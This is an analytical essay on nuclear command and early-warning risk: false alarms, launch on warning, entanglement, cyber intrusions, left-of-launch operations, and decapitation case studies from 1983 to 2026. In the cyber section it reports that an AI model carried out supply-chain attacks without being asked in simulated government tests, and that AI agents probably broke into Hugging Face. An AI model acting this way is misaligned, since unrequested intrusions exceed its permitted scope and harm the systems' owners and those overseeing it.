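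*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) provides the best evidence on Chinese safeguards. Richter and Tom judge that China probably lacks a firm rule requiring two kinds of sensor to agree, even though it now has both satellites and radars. Chinese military writing strongly emphasizes speed. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing a real attack, whereas American analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, the director of a missile-force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed down command.

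Chinese experts know the danger of false alarms. One, writing in the army's newspaper, cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation, and the retired colonel Zhou Bo has warned that higher readiness among all the major powers will make false alarms more likely. But the remedies Richter and Tom found were mostly technical, such as better ways to filter out misleading heat signals. They admit that the real rules are secret and that they cannot be highly confident. Any government would hide such a procedure, so a lack of published discussion is weak evidence about it.

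### Whether to give up the option

Defenders of launch on warning say it discourages an attack on the silos because the attacker may hit only empty ones. Suppose Russia aims two warheads at each of the 400 American ICBMs, with the performance assumed in the earlier silo example. If the United States waits until the attack is over, about 10 missiles survive. If Russia sees an even chance that the United States will launch all 400 in time, it has to expect about 205 to escape destruction.

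A 2019 report by Chambers and colleagues, from what Blair calls the Pentagon's in-house think tank, finds value in the risk that a rushed president might overreact, because this makes Russia less confident that it could control a nuclear war. Blair replies that launch on warning may be "a cosmic mistake waiting to happen". He argues that it adds little to what secure forces and a secure command system would do, and that it is most dangerous at the brink of war, when leaders already expect an attack and are inclined to believe the alarm.

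Blair is more persuasive about the missiles than about the command system. If eight American SSBNs were at sea with 90 warheads each, Russia would already face 720 warheads, and few leaders willing to risk retaliation by 720 would be deterred by 900. But the submarines need an order to fire, and Blair himself expected the command network to collapse within minutes or hours of an attack. This is a reason to repair the command system before giving up launch on warning. A state with few submarines at sea, such as China, would lose more by giving it up.

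Some arms-control advocates want to "de-alert" nuclear missiles, which means changing them so that nobody can fire them within minutes. The most thorough way is to store the warheads separately. In 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but this had little practical effect because crews could restore the targets within minutes.

Opponents of de-alerting argue that it could start a race to re-alert in a crisis. Suppose both sides need 24 hours to make their missiles ready again. If one starts six hours before the other, only it will be able to fire during the last six hours before the other is ready, so each side has a motive to start first. SSBNs hidden at sea reduce this danger, because the side that falls behind can still retaliate.

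A president could also leave the missiles as they are and remove launch on warning from the war plans. This would not start a race, and it would reduce the risk of an American launch on a false alarm even if Russia did not believe the change was real. Russian planners would still have to consider that the silos might be empty, so most of the deterrent effect would remain.

### What AI could add to early warning

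AI could help officers distinguish a real launch from sunlight, harmless rockets or faulty data. Hays thinks a well-designed system could give clearer warnings and so leave more time for more people to confer. But AI cannot help a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon, so it can save time only in assessment, briefing and transmission. A government could use the time saved to let the president deliberate longer or to launch sooner.

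*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one of them, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could let the United States cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is doubtful for a response to an attack, because in Blair's timeline the radars need at least ten minutes to confirm one. A US first strike would not depend on warning, which may be why the figure alarms the researchers. That fear would give China a reason to speed up its own decisions, whether or not the forecast is right.

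An AI system that is usually right could also make its rare mistakes harder to catch. Suppose it cuts false alarms to one in 10,000 days. In the crisis from the Bayes example, officers would then be 99 per cent sure that an alarm was real. But designers would have measured that error rate mostly in peacetime. If jamming, unusual military activity or deception raised the true rate to one in 100 days, an alarm would have only about a 50 per cent chance of being real, and the officers would have no way of knowing that the rate had changed. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that two Chinese military institutes published an analysis that year of the risk that AI will amplify false data.

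Combining the sensors' data creates a more specific danger. Richter and Tom describe Chinese research that uses machine learning to merge readings from many sensors into one assessment. This can be faster and more accurate, and it keeps working if one sensor fails. But officers may no longer be able to tell whether two kinds of sensor independently detected the missiles or whether one bad reading changed the result. In 1979 and 1980, American officers could check by phoning the stations. Richter and Tom suggest that using a separate algorithm for each kind of sensor would preserve this check, and a combined assessment could still appear beside the separate ones.

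The United States has a similar problem. It plans to use many more satellites, some of them commercial, and Hays points out that the additional satellites have not passed the strict certification that today's nuclear warning satellites have. Officials have not decided how much weight to give their data when it conflicts with a certified satellite's.

Pledges of human control do little to reduce the risk from false alarms if they cover only the decision to fire. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, made a broader pledge that covers the warning as well as the launch. He told the Senate that a human would stay in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions.

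## Conventional and cyber attacks that reach nuclear command

In the four false alarms, warning systems showed missiles that did not exist. In a conventional war, officers might instead lose a satellite or radar to an enemy attack. The enemy may only have wanted to help its own conventional missiles get through, but the victim may also need that satellite or radar to detect a nuclear attack. This is an example of entanglement, the sharing of systems, sites or threats between nuclear and conventional forces, so that conventional attacks endanger nuclear ones. Because of entanglement, a state can threaten its rival's ability to retaliate without intending to.

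### Shared satellites, radars and bases

*Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives examples from the United States, Russia and China. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles but also alert the defences against conventional ones, so China might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles past those defences. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack them to protect its own satellites. Some Chinese bases run both nuclear and conventional missile brigades. A navy hunting attack submarines may also sink an SSBN by mistake.

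Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls strikes on command equipment shared by nuclear and conventional forces "incidental attacks" and expects them to become more tempting. Long-range hypersonic gliders, for example, are largely invisible to early-warning radars, so satellites are probably the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deploys conventional gliders, Russia's early-warning satellites will become useful in a conventional war, giving the United States a new reason to attack them. Cost-cutting since the Cold War has also left the American command system with fewer backups, so each loss does more harm.

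In a journal article, Acton (2018), in *Escalation through Entanglement*, distinguishes three ways such attacks could lead to nuclear war:

- **Crisis instability.** The victim fears losing its nuclear forces and takes risks to save them. If Russia lost its early-warning satellites, it might prepare its ICBMs to launch at very short notice in case its radars were next.
- **Misinterpreted warning.** The victim's forces are secure, but it takes an attack on its sensors as preparation for a nuclear strike.
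- **The damage-limitation window.** The victim does not expect a nuclear attack soon, but it is losing the sensors it would need to find and destroy the enemy's mobile missiles if the war turned nuclear later. It may decide to act while it still can.

An attack on a satellite seems more alarming if the victim thinks such attacks are unusual in a conventional war. Suppose American officials see a 5 per cent chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike, and a 90 per cent chance that it would blind their satellites before such a strike. If they see only a 5 per cent chance that China would blind the satellites for purely conventional reasons, losing them raises the officials' estimate that China is preparing a nuclear strike from 5 to 49 per cent. If they put the chance of a conventional attack on the satellites at 30 per cent, the estimate rises only to 14 per cent.

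Acton's simplest remedy is therefore to teach leaders in peacetime that an enemy may have ordinary military reasons for attacking such targets. This would do little about the damage-limitation window, because the victim loses the sensors whatever the attacker intended.

### Missiles that can carry either warhead

China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can take a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An American commander who attacked DF-26s to protect an air base could destroy part of China's nuclear force without knowing it.

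Governments have often misjudged whether weapons were nuclear. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent Cuba about 80 coastal-defence cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, explains that American intelligence thought they were conventional, so the plans for invading Cuba seriously underestimated its defences. In 1973 the United States made the opposite mistake, believing that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt, and this helped prompt the American alert that year. In 2017 North Korea described an exercise by American B-1B bombers as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", although those bombers had lost their nuclear role in 1994. North Korea may have believed this, or it may have been propaganda.

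Confusion before a launch can last for days or weeks, long enough for a government to move its forces or attack the suspect missiles. Such confusion can also affect states that cannot launch on warning.

States keep dual-use missiles partly because one missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead costs much less than two separate ones. China may also benefit if the United States hesitates to attack its conventional missiles because they might be nuclear-armed. Dual-use missiles can therefore discourage an attack, but they also make an attack more dangerous if it happens.

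### Why a brief disruption looks so threatening

Press argues that even a brief disruption of a command system can look like the start of a disarming strike, because delaying a launch order may give other weapons time to destroy the missiles. In Blair's timeline, the last American ICBMs leave their silos just as the first Russian warheads land, so a five-minute delay could catch many of the missiles on the ground.

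American conventional war plans make such failures likely. According to Press, almost every major American operation since 1991 has opened with air and missile attacks on radars, military communications and leaders. The American and Israeli bombing of Iran fits this pattern. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* recounts that it killed the country's supreme leader and many of its commanders. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the same campaign against a nuclear-armed state could amount to a decapitation strike even if Washington wanted to keep the war conventional.

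Some states would feel threatened sooner than others. Press points out that Pakistan, North Korea and Russia rely on nuclear weapons to deter or stop a stronger conventional enemy. To use a few weapons this way, a government must know how the battle is going and which of its weapons have survived, send new targets to their crews, and still be able to negotiate afterwards. Bombing could take away these abilities while leaving the state able to send a simple order to retaliate. Press would be surprised if a major conventional war in Korea did not go nuclear. He considers the risk in the Baltic less serious but still very worrying.

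Kroenig and Massa reject the "use it or lose it" logic behind these fears in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* They add that states have often used dual-capable systems in war without causing nuclear escalation. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones attacked an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, in May 2024, which gives their view some support.

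Their objection is strong when a state could still retaliate after losing some weapons, because firing the rest would start the nuclear war it fears. It is weaker when a state expects to lose nearly everything. The historical evidence is also limited. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see the attack on the radar as the start of a disarming strike. The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan lasted only four days. No nuclear power has carried out a long bombing campaign against another's command system.

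### The trouble with secret intrusions

A missile can deter an enemy that knows about it, because the enemy can do little to stop it. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés. A victim that learns of a cyber intrusion, however, can usually fix the flaw it exploits. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, conclude that such intrusions are much more useful for fighting a war than for preventing one.

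The example of a government that would lose 20 by conceding a dispute shows how this could start a war. Suppose the government has secretly broken into its rival's command system and thinks this has an 80 per cent chance of preventing retaliation. Its expected loss from striking first falls from 90 to 18, so it would rather strike than concede. The rival doesn't know about the intrusion, so it believes the government would still lose 90 by striking first. It expects the government to back down, and stands firm. Each side thinks it has the advantage and reasons soundly from what it knows.

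If the government revealed the intrusion to try to win the dispute, evidence detailed enough to convince the rival would probably also show it what to fix. The government's expected loss would then return to 90.

The 80 per cent figure may also be wrong. If the true chance of preventing retaliation is 20 per cent, the expected loss from striking first is 72. The government would find the true chance hard to check, since a test on the rival's real command system could expose the intrusion.

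Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, lists 21 ways in which cyber operations could contribute to nuclear escalation. He thinks all 21 are very unlikely but rates four as clearly plausible. He considers the secrecy problem the most dangerous because clear-thinking governments could fall into it, while most of the others require panic, misjudgement or a technical error. He does not believe that trust in its hackers would lead a government to launch a surprise attack in peacetime.

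A victim that discovers an intrusion may not be able to tell whether it is for spying or sabotage, because both need similar access. The victim might assume the worst and put its forces on alert. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that it might instead compromise, because it has learned that its position is weaker than it thought. Despite these risks, NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* predicts that governments will find limited or reversible attacks on command systems attractive early in a crisis. Such an attack shows the rival that the attacker is willing to take risks, gives the attacker a military advantage if fighting follows, and stays largely out of public view.

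During the Cold War, the United States apparently considered blocking Soviet communications just before an attack. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about an American programme called Canopy Wing, which included plans to do this. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone seriously planned to do it without also striking Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviet Union would eventually have restored its communications and expected an attack.

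### How hard nuclear networks are to reach

Governments reveal little about how they connect their nuclear command networks. In 2015 Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that the ageing American systems still worked but that the risk of failure was increasing. According to the public summary of an audit that year, "known capability gaps or deficiencies remain". Until 2019 one American system for sending orders to the nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks. Old equipment like this is hard to maintain, but hackers have few ways to reach a computer that is not connected to the internet. Newer systems can detect faults and confirm orders more reliably, but Lindsay warns that they give attackers more ways to get in.

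Even a system isolated from the internet can be attacked, as Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyber operation against Iran's uranium enrichment, showed. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the flaws it used were repaired within weeks of its discovery. Lindsay expects a working nuclear command system to be an even harder target. The attacker would need to spy for a long time, have expert knowledge of the equipment, rehearse the attack, and understand how officers would work around a failure. He thinks the danger is greatest when a strong cyber power faces a small arsenal with weak defences, as the United States does with North Korea.

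AI could speed up some of this work. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model before release, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. Without being asked, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through a supplier's software, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. An earlier model did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Outside simulations, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

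None of these cases involved a nuclear command network. They suggest that AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software it can reach. They do not show that it could get into an isolated network or obtain secret designs, or that a government could be confident of stopping retaliation. The supply-chain result is the most relevant, because even an isolated network uses equipment and software that somebody else made.

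Defenders are using AI as well. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, mentions work on AI for the cybersecurity of American NC3, but describes AI in nuclear operations as a whole as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that safety and security rules for nuclear systems that use AI do not yet exist, and calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed state.

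### Stopping missiles before they are fired

"Left of launch" operations are meant to disable missiles before they are fired. The name comes from a timeline on which everything before the launch lies to the left. The heads of the US Army and Navy used the term in a 2014 memo on missile defence. The term now covers cyberattacks and sabotage as well as air or missile strikes on launchers.

The New Republic describes the approach as successful against North Korean missile tests under President Barack Obama. Lindsay says only that the United States "may have" interfered with North Korea's missiles, and considers such methods very difficult. Missile tests often fail without sabotage, so a run of failures is weak evidence of it. Stopping a wartime salvo would also be much harder than disrupting a test. If an operation had an independent 80 per cent chance of disabling each of ten missiles, it would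 stop all ten only about 11 per cent of the time.

The New Republic also claims that the kind of AI that helped find targets in Iran is now spreading to left-of-launch operations. Its main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for AI that supports strategic decisions and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. The company's AI could therefore play a role in such operations, but this is not evidence that anyone has used it to disable a missile.

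Rhombus's system reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were correct. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a system predicts rare events. Suppose the system correctly predicts 78 per cent of nuclear launches and wrongly predicts one on 22 per cent of other days. If the chance of a launch on a given day is 1 in 1,000, a launch prediction has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of being right. A government that attacked launchers on such a warning would almost certainly start a war by mistake.

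Better intelligence could also prevent that mistake. The company Rhombus, again by its own account, helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation to use nuclear weapons.

The effect on rivals does not depend on how well the AI works. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that an American missile-defence review had in effect made attacks on launchers a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept the American claim that such plans were defensive. A state that expects its missiles to be attacked before launch has more reason to fire early or to let local commanders decide whether to fire.

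### Promises not to attack command systems

Several proposals would have nuclear powers agree to leave each other's command systems alone. Acton suggests a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude and a norm against any cyber interference with command systems. He expects both to be very hard to define and put into practice.

The limit on anti-satellite tests looks easier to verify. The most important warning and communications satellites spend most of their time very far from Earth, and other countries would have a good chance of tracking an interceptor or debris from a test at that height. A state that had never tested such a weapon could not be sure it worked. The limit would not address other threats, including jamming and satellites that can manoeuvre close to their targets.

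Nobody has a good way to verify a promise about cyber operations. Inspectors would need access to the most secret tools of a country's intelligence agencies. A state could search its own networks, but it might miss an intrusion, and accusing the intruder would reveal what the state can detect. Lindsay objects that such agreements ask governments to promise not to lie, which gives a dishonest government cover.

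Countries find it harder to promise not to attack nuclear command systems that also serve conventional forces. If the United States agreed not to attack the communications that China uses for nuclear orders, it might also protect the links that direct Chinese conventional missiles. China could move its nuclear orders to a separate network, but this would cost money, and a list of protected sites would help an attacker if the agreement collapsed. The United States would also have to give up part of its strategy for limiting the damage from a nuclear war, which would probably include attacks on the enemy's command system.

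An unverifiable promise could still have some value if it made commanders get political approval before attacking certain targets. Acton and colleagues suggest that China and the United States could begin with a joint statement recognising the danger of such attacks, but they consider unilateral steps the only realistic approach while relations are so poor. Each government could check its war plans for attacks that a rival might mistake for nuclear preparations, and build command systems that keep working after losing a satellite or a radar. Such resilient systems seem more valuable than any promise about cyber operations because they help even if the rival cheats.

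## Whether leaders have acted on the fear of decapitation

Most of the dangers described so far come from models and war plans. A few governments have had good reason to think that an enemy might kill their leaders or cut their communications, and none of them used a nuclear weapon in response. It is harder to establish how frightened they were, because governments often hide fear and sometimes fake it.

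### What Soviet leaders had to fear

In December 1979 NATO decided to base new American missiles in Western Europe. On 25 July 1980 President Carter signed PD-59, a nuclear targeting directive. American newspapers, starting with the Boston Globe on 3 August, reported that the United States planned to target Soviet leaders. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), Secretary of State Edmund Muskie learned of the directive from the press. His adviser on Soviet affairs, Marshall Shulman, warned that the reported emphasis on leaders and command systems could "only increase Soviet perceptions of vulnerability".

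The leak revealed the alarming part of the policy without the part that might have reassured Moscow. PD-59 let planners either attack the Soviet system of political control promptly or hold those attacks back. Another targeting directive, which the National Security Archive has published, called for attacks on the national leadership to be "withheld for a protracted period", but Soviet leaders had no way of knowing this. An option to launch on warning, which White House staff had objected was very dangerous, also stayed secret.

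The Pershing II missiles, due in West Germany at the end of 1983, made the threat more immediate. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* puts their flight time to Moscow at five to six minutes, about half that of a missile from a nearby submarine. American officials said the missile could not reach Moscow, but Soviet officials said it could. The commander of Soviet missile defences called the missiles a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". A CIA paper published by the National Security Archive (2025) concluded that Pershing II gave the Soviet Union another incentive to strike pre-emptively once it judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

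Soviet leaders do not seem to have thought that this moment was near. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Miles writes that their worst fear was that accurate new American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet force and President Reagan's planned missile defences would stop the rest. Most of these weapons did not yet exist in 1983. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, told the chief of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to win without fighting.

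Andropov had no Western audience in that conversation, so it is better evidence than his speeches. In the threshold model, a rival's new decapitation weapons should raise a government's estimate of the chance of attack, but Andropov's estimate appears to have stayed low. He worried mainly about the balance of power later in the decade. That worry is a motive for preventive attack, but the Soviet government instead tried to stop the deployment with propaganda and diplomacy.

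### A computer to predict the attack

The KGB also tried to make sure it would see an attack coming. Project RYaN, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", collected possible signs of Western preparations. KGB officers were to look for unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives, museums packing away their treasures and the mass slaughter of livestock. Computers would combine the reports. The final list, which the KGB and its allies completed only in 1986, had 292 indicators. If each had a 1 per cent chance of appearing on an ordinary day for an innocent reason, an average of about three would appear each day.

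In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body, completed a secret review of these events. The review described RYaN as part of a cycle in which anxious leaders asked for more reports, which made them more anxious. This resembles Schelling's account of how a warning system can trap calm governments. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, said that officers at KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it.

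Miles shows that RYaN was not ready to do this in 1983. The KGB had sent preliminary instructions to some of its foreign stations only that February. In October, a month before the supposed crisis, the head of its foreign intelligence told the East Germans that "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, considered the project a waste of time. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) recounts that RYaN's computer model, which had 40,000 weighted factors, calculated that Soviet power would fall to 45 per cent of America's by 1984. That was bad news for the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, but it did not mean that an attack was coming.

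### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran in early November and had some new features. British intelligence noted that it used new message formats and simulated a rise from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier exercises had started at general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

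Western intelligence then saw an unusual Soviet response. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and the Warsaw Pact suspended all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level. In a memo he wrote as he retired in 1989, he said that one Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and asked what might have happened if the Americans had responded in kind.

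His memo prompted the 1990 review, which drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Jones and colleagues quote its best-known conclusion, that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It was less sure about the top commanders, and said the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 had found no real Soviet fear of imminent war.

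The review saw the Soviet side almost entirely through Western intelligence. Miles used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, and found no sign that leaders expected an attack or considered striking first:

- An East German military report described the exercise's script in advance, and explained that the nuclear escalation in it served the purposes of training.
- An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war.
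- Soviet officers monitored NATO's channels for ordering nuclear use and believed they would recognise a real order.
- The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. At its first meeting after Able Archer, it discussed only domestic business.

Miles also says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use. Soviet leaders would have been unlikely to end it then if they feared the exercise was hiding an attack. According to the American review, however, most aircraft were grounded until the 10th, so the two events may not have coincided so closely. Miles adds that in September that year the General Staff had immediately accepted Stanislav Petrov's verdict of a false alarm.

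The claim that Moscow nearly panicked comes mainly from Gordievsky. He remembered a telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time do not recall it. Miles thinks Gordievsky most likely misread a report of unfounded rumours.

There are gaps in Miles's evidence too. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and retired generals may not like to admit that an exercise frightened them. In February 1984 a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. Officers can have many reasons to write this, including wanting larger budgets, but they were not writing for Western readers. The State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memo, from its official online history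 after American courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memo. The National Security Archive has republished the pages.

The two accounts conflict less than Perroots and Miles suggest. Perroots was describing air units in Central Europe, while Miles is mainly describing the leaders in Moscow, whose approval a pre-emptive strike required. An air army could load its bombs while the Politburo discussed the economy. Miles is probably right that nobody was close to choosing war, but this does not answer Perroots's question, because the leaders might soon have had reason to be afraid if each side's commanders had kept matching the other's alerts.

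The Americans, at least, showed some restraint. The White House had kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. A week after it ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. The Soviet Union went on to complete Perimeter, a slower and more considered response to the fear of decapitation than an alert.

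### South Korea's plan to kill Kim

South Korea has openly threatened to kill North Korea's leaders. In September 2016, after the North's fifth nuclear test, South Korea announced a plan called Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation. If the North used nuclear weapons, South Korean missiles and special forces would attack Kim Jong Un, his commanders and the parts of Pyongyang where they might be hiding. In December 2017 the South Korean army set up a brigade of about 1,000 soldiers for the mission. In October 2024 South Korea paraded the Hyunmoo-5, a missile reported to carry an eight-tonne conventional warhead for destroying bunkers.

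South Korea has no nuclear weapons of its own, so it threatens what Kim presumably values most, his own life. But it also has a plan, called Kill Chain, to destroy the North's missiles when a launch looks imminent, so Kim cannot tell whether a missile aimed at his bunker would come before or after he had used a nuclear weapon. Either way, it would reach him within minutes.

North Korea has responded with a law and military exercises. In a 2022 law, it threatened automatic retaliation for an attack on its command system. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, reports that the country now regularly simulates nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command centres in the South, so it is threatening its enemy's command system as well as protecting its own. Han estimates that it has 60 to 100 weapons, with enough material for perhaps 7 to 18 more each year. A larger arsenal is harder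 to destroy, but it requires more officers who can act if they lose contact with the capital.

It is difficult to say how much of this South Korea caused. Seoul played down its plan in 2019, during a period of diplomacy, and revived it in 2022, the year of the law. The timing is consistent with South Korean influence, but North Korea also fears the United States and had been building nuclear weapons long before 2016. North Korea has faced an explicit decapitation threat for ten years without attacking first.

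The Atlantic Council's *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (2026) forecasts a growing risk of a limited North Korean nuclear attack over the coming decade. After such an attack, South Korea would have to decide whether to carry out its threat to kill a leader who had used one or two weapons and still had dozens left. Killing him could set off the retaliation that the allies most wanted to prevent.

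### The missile that hit Nur Khan

On 7 May 2025 India attacked targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people, mostly civilians, at Pahalgam in Kashmir. Late on 9 May, explosions struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the capital. The Express Tribune notes that the base lies a few kilometres from the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

An unnamed American official told the New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command. The official added that India's strike on the Nur Khan air base "could have been interpreted as a warning" that India was able to do this, according to The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025). The Express Tribune wrote that Pakistan reportedly did interpret the strike that way, but the quotation supports only the claim that it could have. The New York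 Times also reported that it was unclear whether intelligence pointed to a rapid and perhaps nuclear escalation.

Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile heading for the base was nuclear-armed. Outlook India's *Pakistan PM’s Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike* quotes him as saying that a mistake could have led to a full-scale nuclear conflict. A BrahMos covers nearly a kilometre a second, so it would have been 30 to 45 kilometres away when the military detected it. That is plausible for a low-flying missile, which radar detects late. His conclusion is much less plausible, because Pakistan is thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles and could hardly have launched a nuclear strike in that time. The military would have known that the explosion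 at Nur Khan was conventional before it could have prepared a nuclear response.

Press reports at the time added to the alarm. Nukta's *Pakistan summons top nuclear meeting* reported that the government had convened the National Command Authority, the committee that controls the weapons. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, a Pakistani view of the crisis, maintains that it never met. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) recalls that in February 2019, after a much smaller Indian air raid at Balakot, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that the committee was convening. If Akhtar is right, Pakistan made less use of the nuclear threat in 2025 than in 2019, although the attack was heavier. But a rumour of a meeting can also work as a threat, and the United States announced a ceasefire on 10 May.

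Pakistan's own missiles posed a similar problem for India. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) points out that India might have mistaken any of them for the start of a nuclear attack, which limited Pakistan's choices. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new rocket force armed only with conventional weapons. War on the Rocks explains that it answers to army headquarters and has personnel and channels of command separate from those of the nuclear forces.

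This is a sensible response to entanglement, and governments have rarely changed their forces for that reason. It should make a Pakistani conventional missile less alarming to India, provided India can tell which force fired it. It also gives Pakistan more ways to fight without using nuclear weapons, so the next war may start more easily.

### The killing of Ali Khamenei

In February 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. According to Bennett's *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (2026), American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. Both countries had unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were, but the structure of Iran's government survived.

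Iran's ability to fire missiles also survived. On 20 March it launched two at the American and British base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away and twice its declared limit on missile range. Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him 12 days earlier and was in hiding. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, attributes the launch to commanders acting for an absent leader, though the government denied it. The war suggests that a powerful attacker can find and kill leaders more easily than many people assumed, but that killing them does not stop the surviving officers from retaliating.

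A nuclear state might be either easier or harder than Iran to stop from retaliating. Iran's officers were firing conventional missiles, so they needed no nuclear codes or warheads from a guarded store. A nuclear state with tight central control might have been unable to respond. But nuclear states have thought about this problem for decades, and some have given subordinates the means to act. Bennett doubts that the allies would ever know as much about where North Korea's leaders are as was known about Iran's. He concludes that the American promise to end Kim's regime after a nuclear attack depends on doing what the United States could not do in Tehran.

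The killing also seems to have made Iran less restrained. On 31 October Mojtaba Khamenei's website published an order to answer threats with "no geographical limit". In an opinion article, Isfahani argues that Iran is now racing towards a nuclear weapon and the long-range missiles to carry it. It is not certain who wrote the order, since no verified picture or recording of Mojtaba has appeared since February.

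Many news reports linked the killing to North Korea's new constitution, which its parliament approved on 22 March. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* quoted Andrei Lankov, a North Korea specialist in Seoul, as saying that the country's leaders "must now be terrified". Lankov was inferring Kim's feelings from outside. Events in Iran cannot have caused the automatic-retaliation clause, because it was already in the 2022 law.

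The war more plausibly encouraged Kim to put the power to delegate into the constitution. A clause could be added in a few weeks, which is a short time to draft a whole constitution. The best-documented reaction of a nuclear state to Khamenei's death is thus a public reminder that killing Kim might not prevent retaliation, a much milder step than an alert or an attack.

### What the missing first strike proves

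In these cases, fear mostly changed what governments did in peacetime. They built warning projects, wrote rules for retaliation without the leader, and separated one kind of missile from another. The Soviet air alert of 1983 is the main example of forces preparing for nuclear use within days, but it is unclear how much of that alert came from fear. When the immediate danger was greatest, the people in charge usually waited. This pattern suggests that a decapitation threat usually raises the risk of accidental or unauthorised launch, through delegation and haste, and much more rarely leads to deliberate pre-emption.

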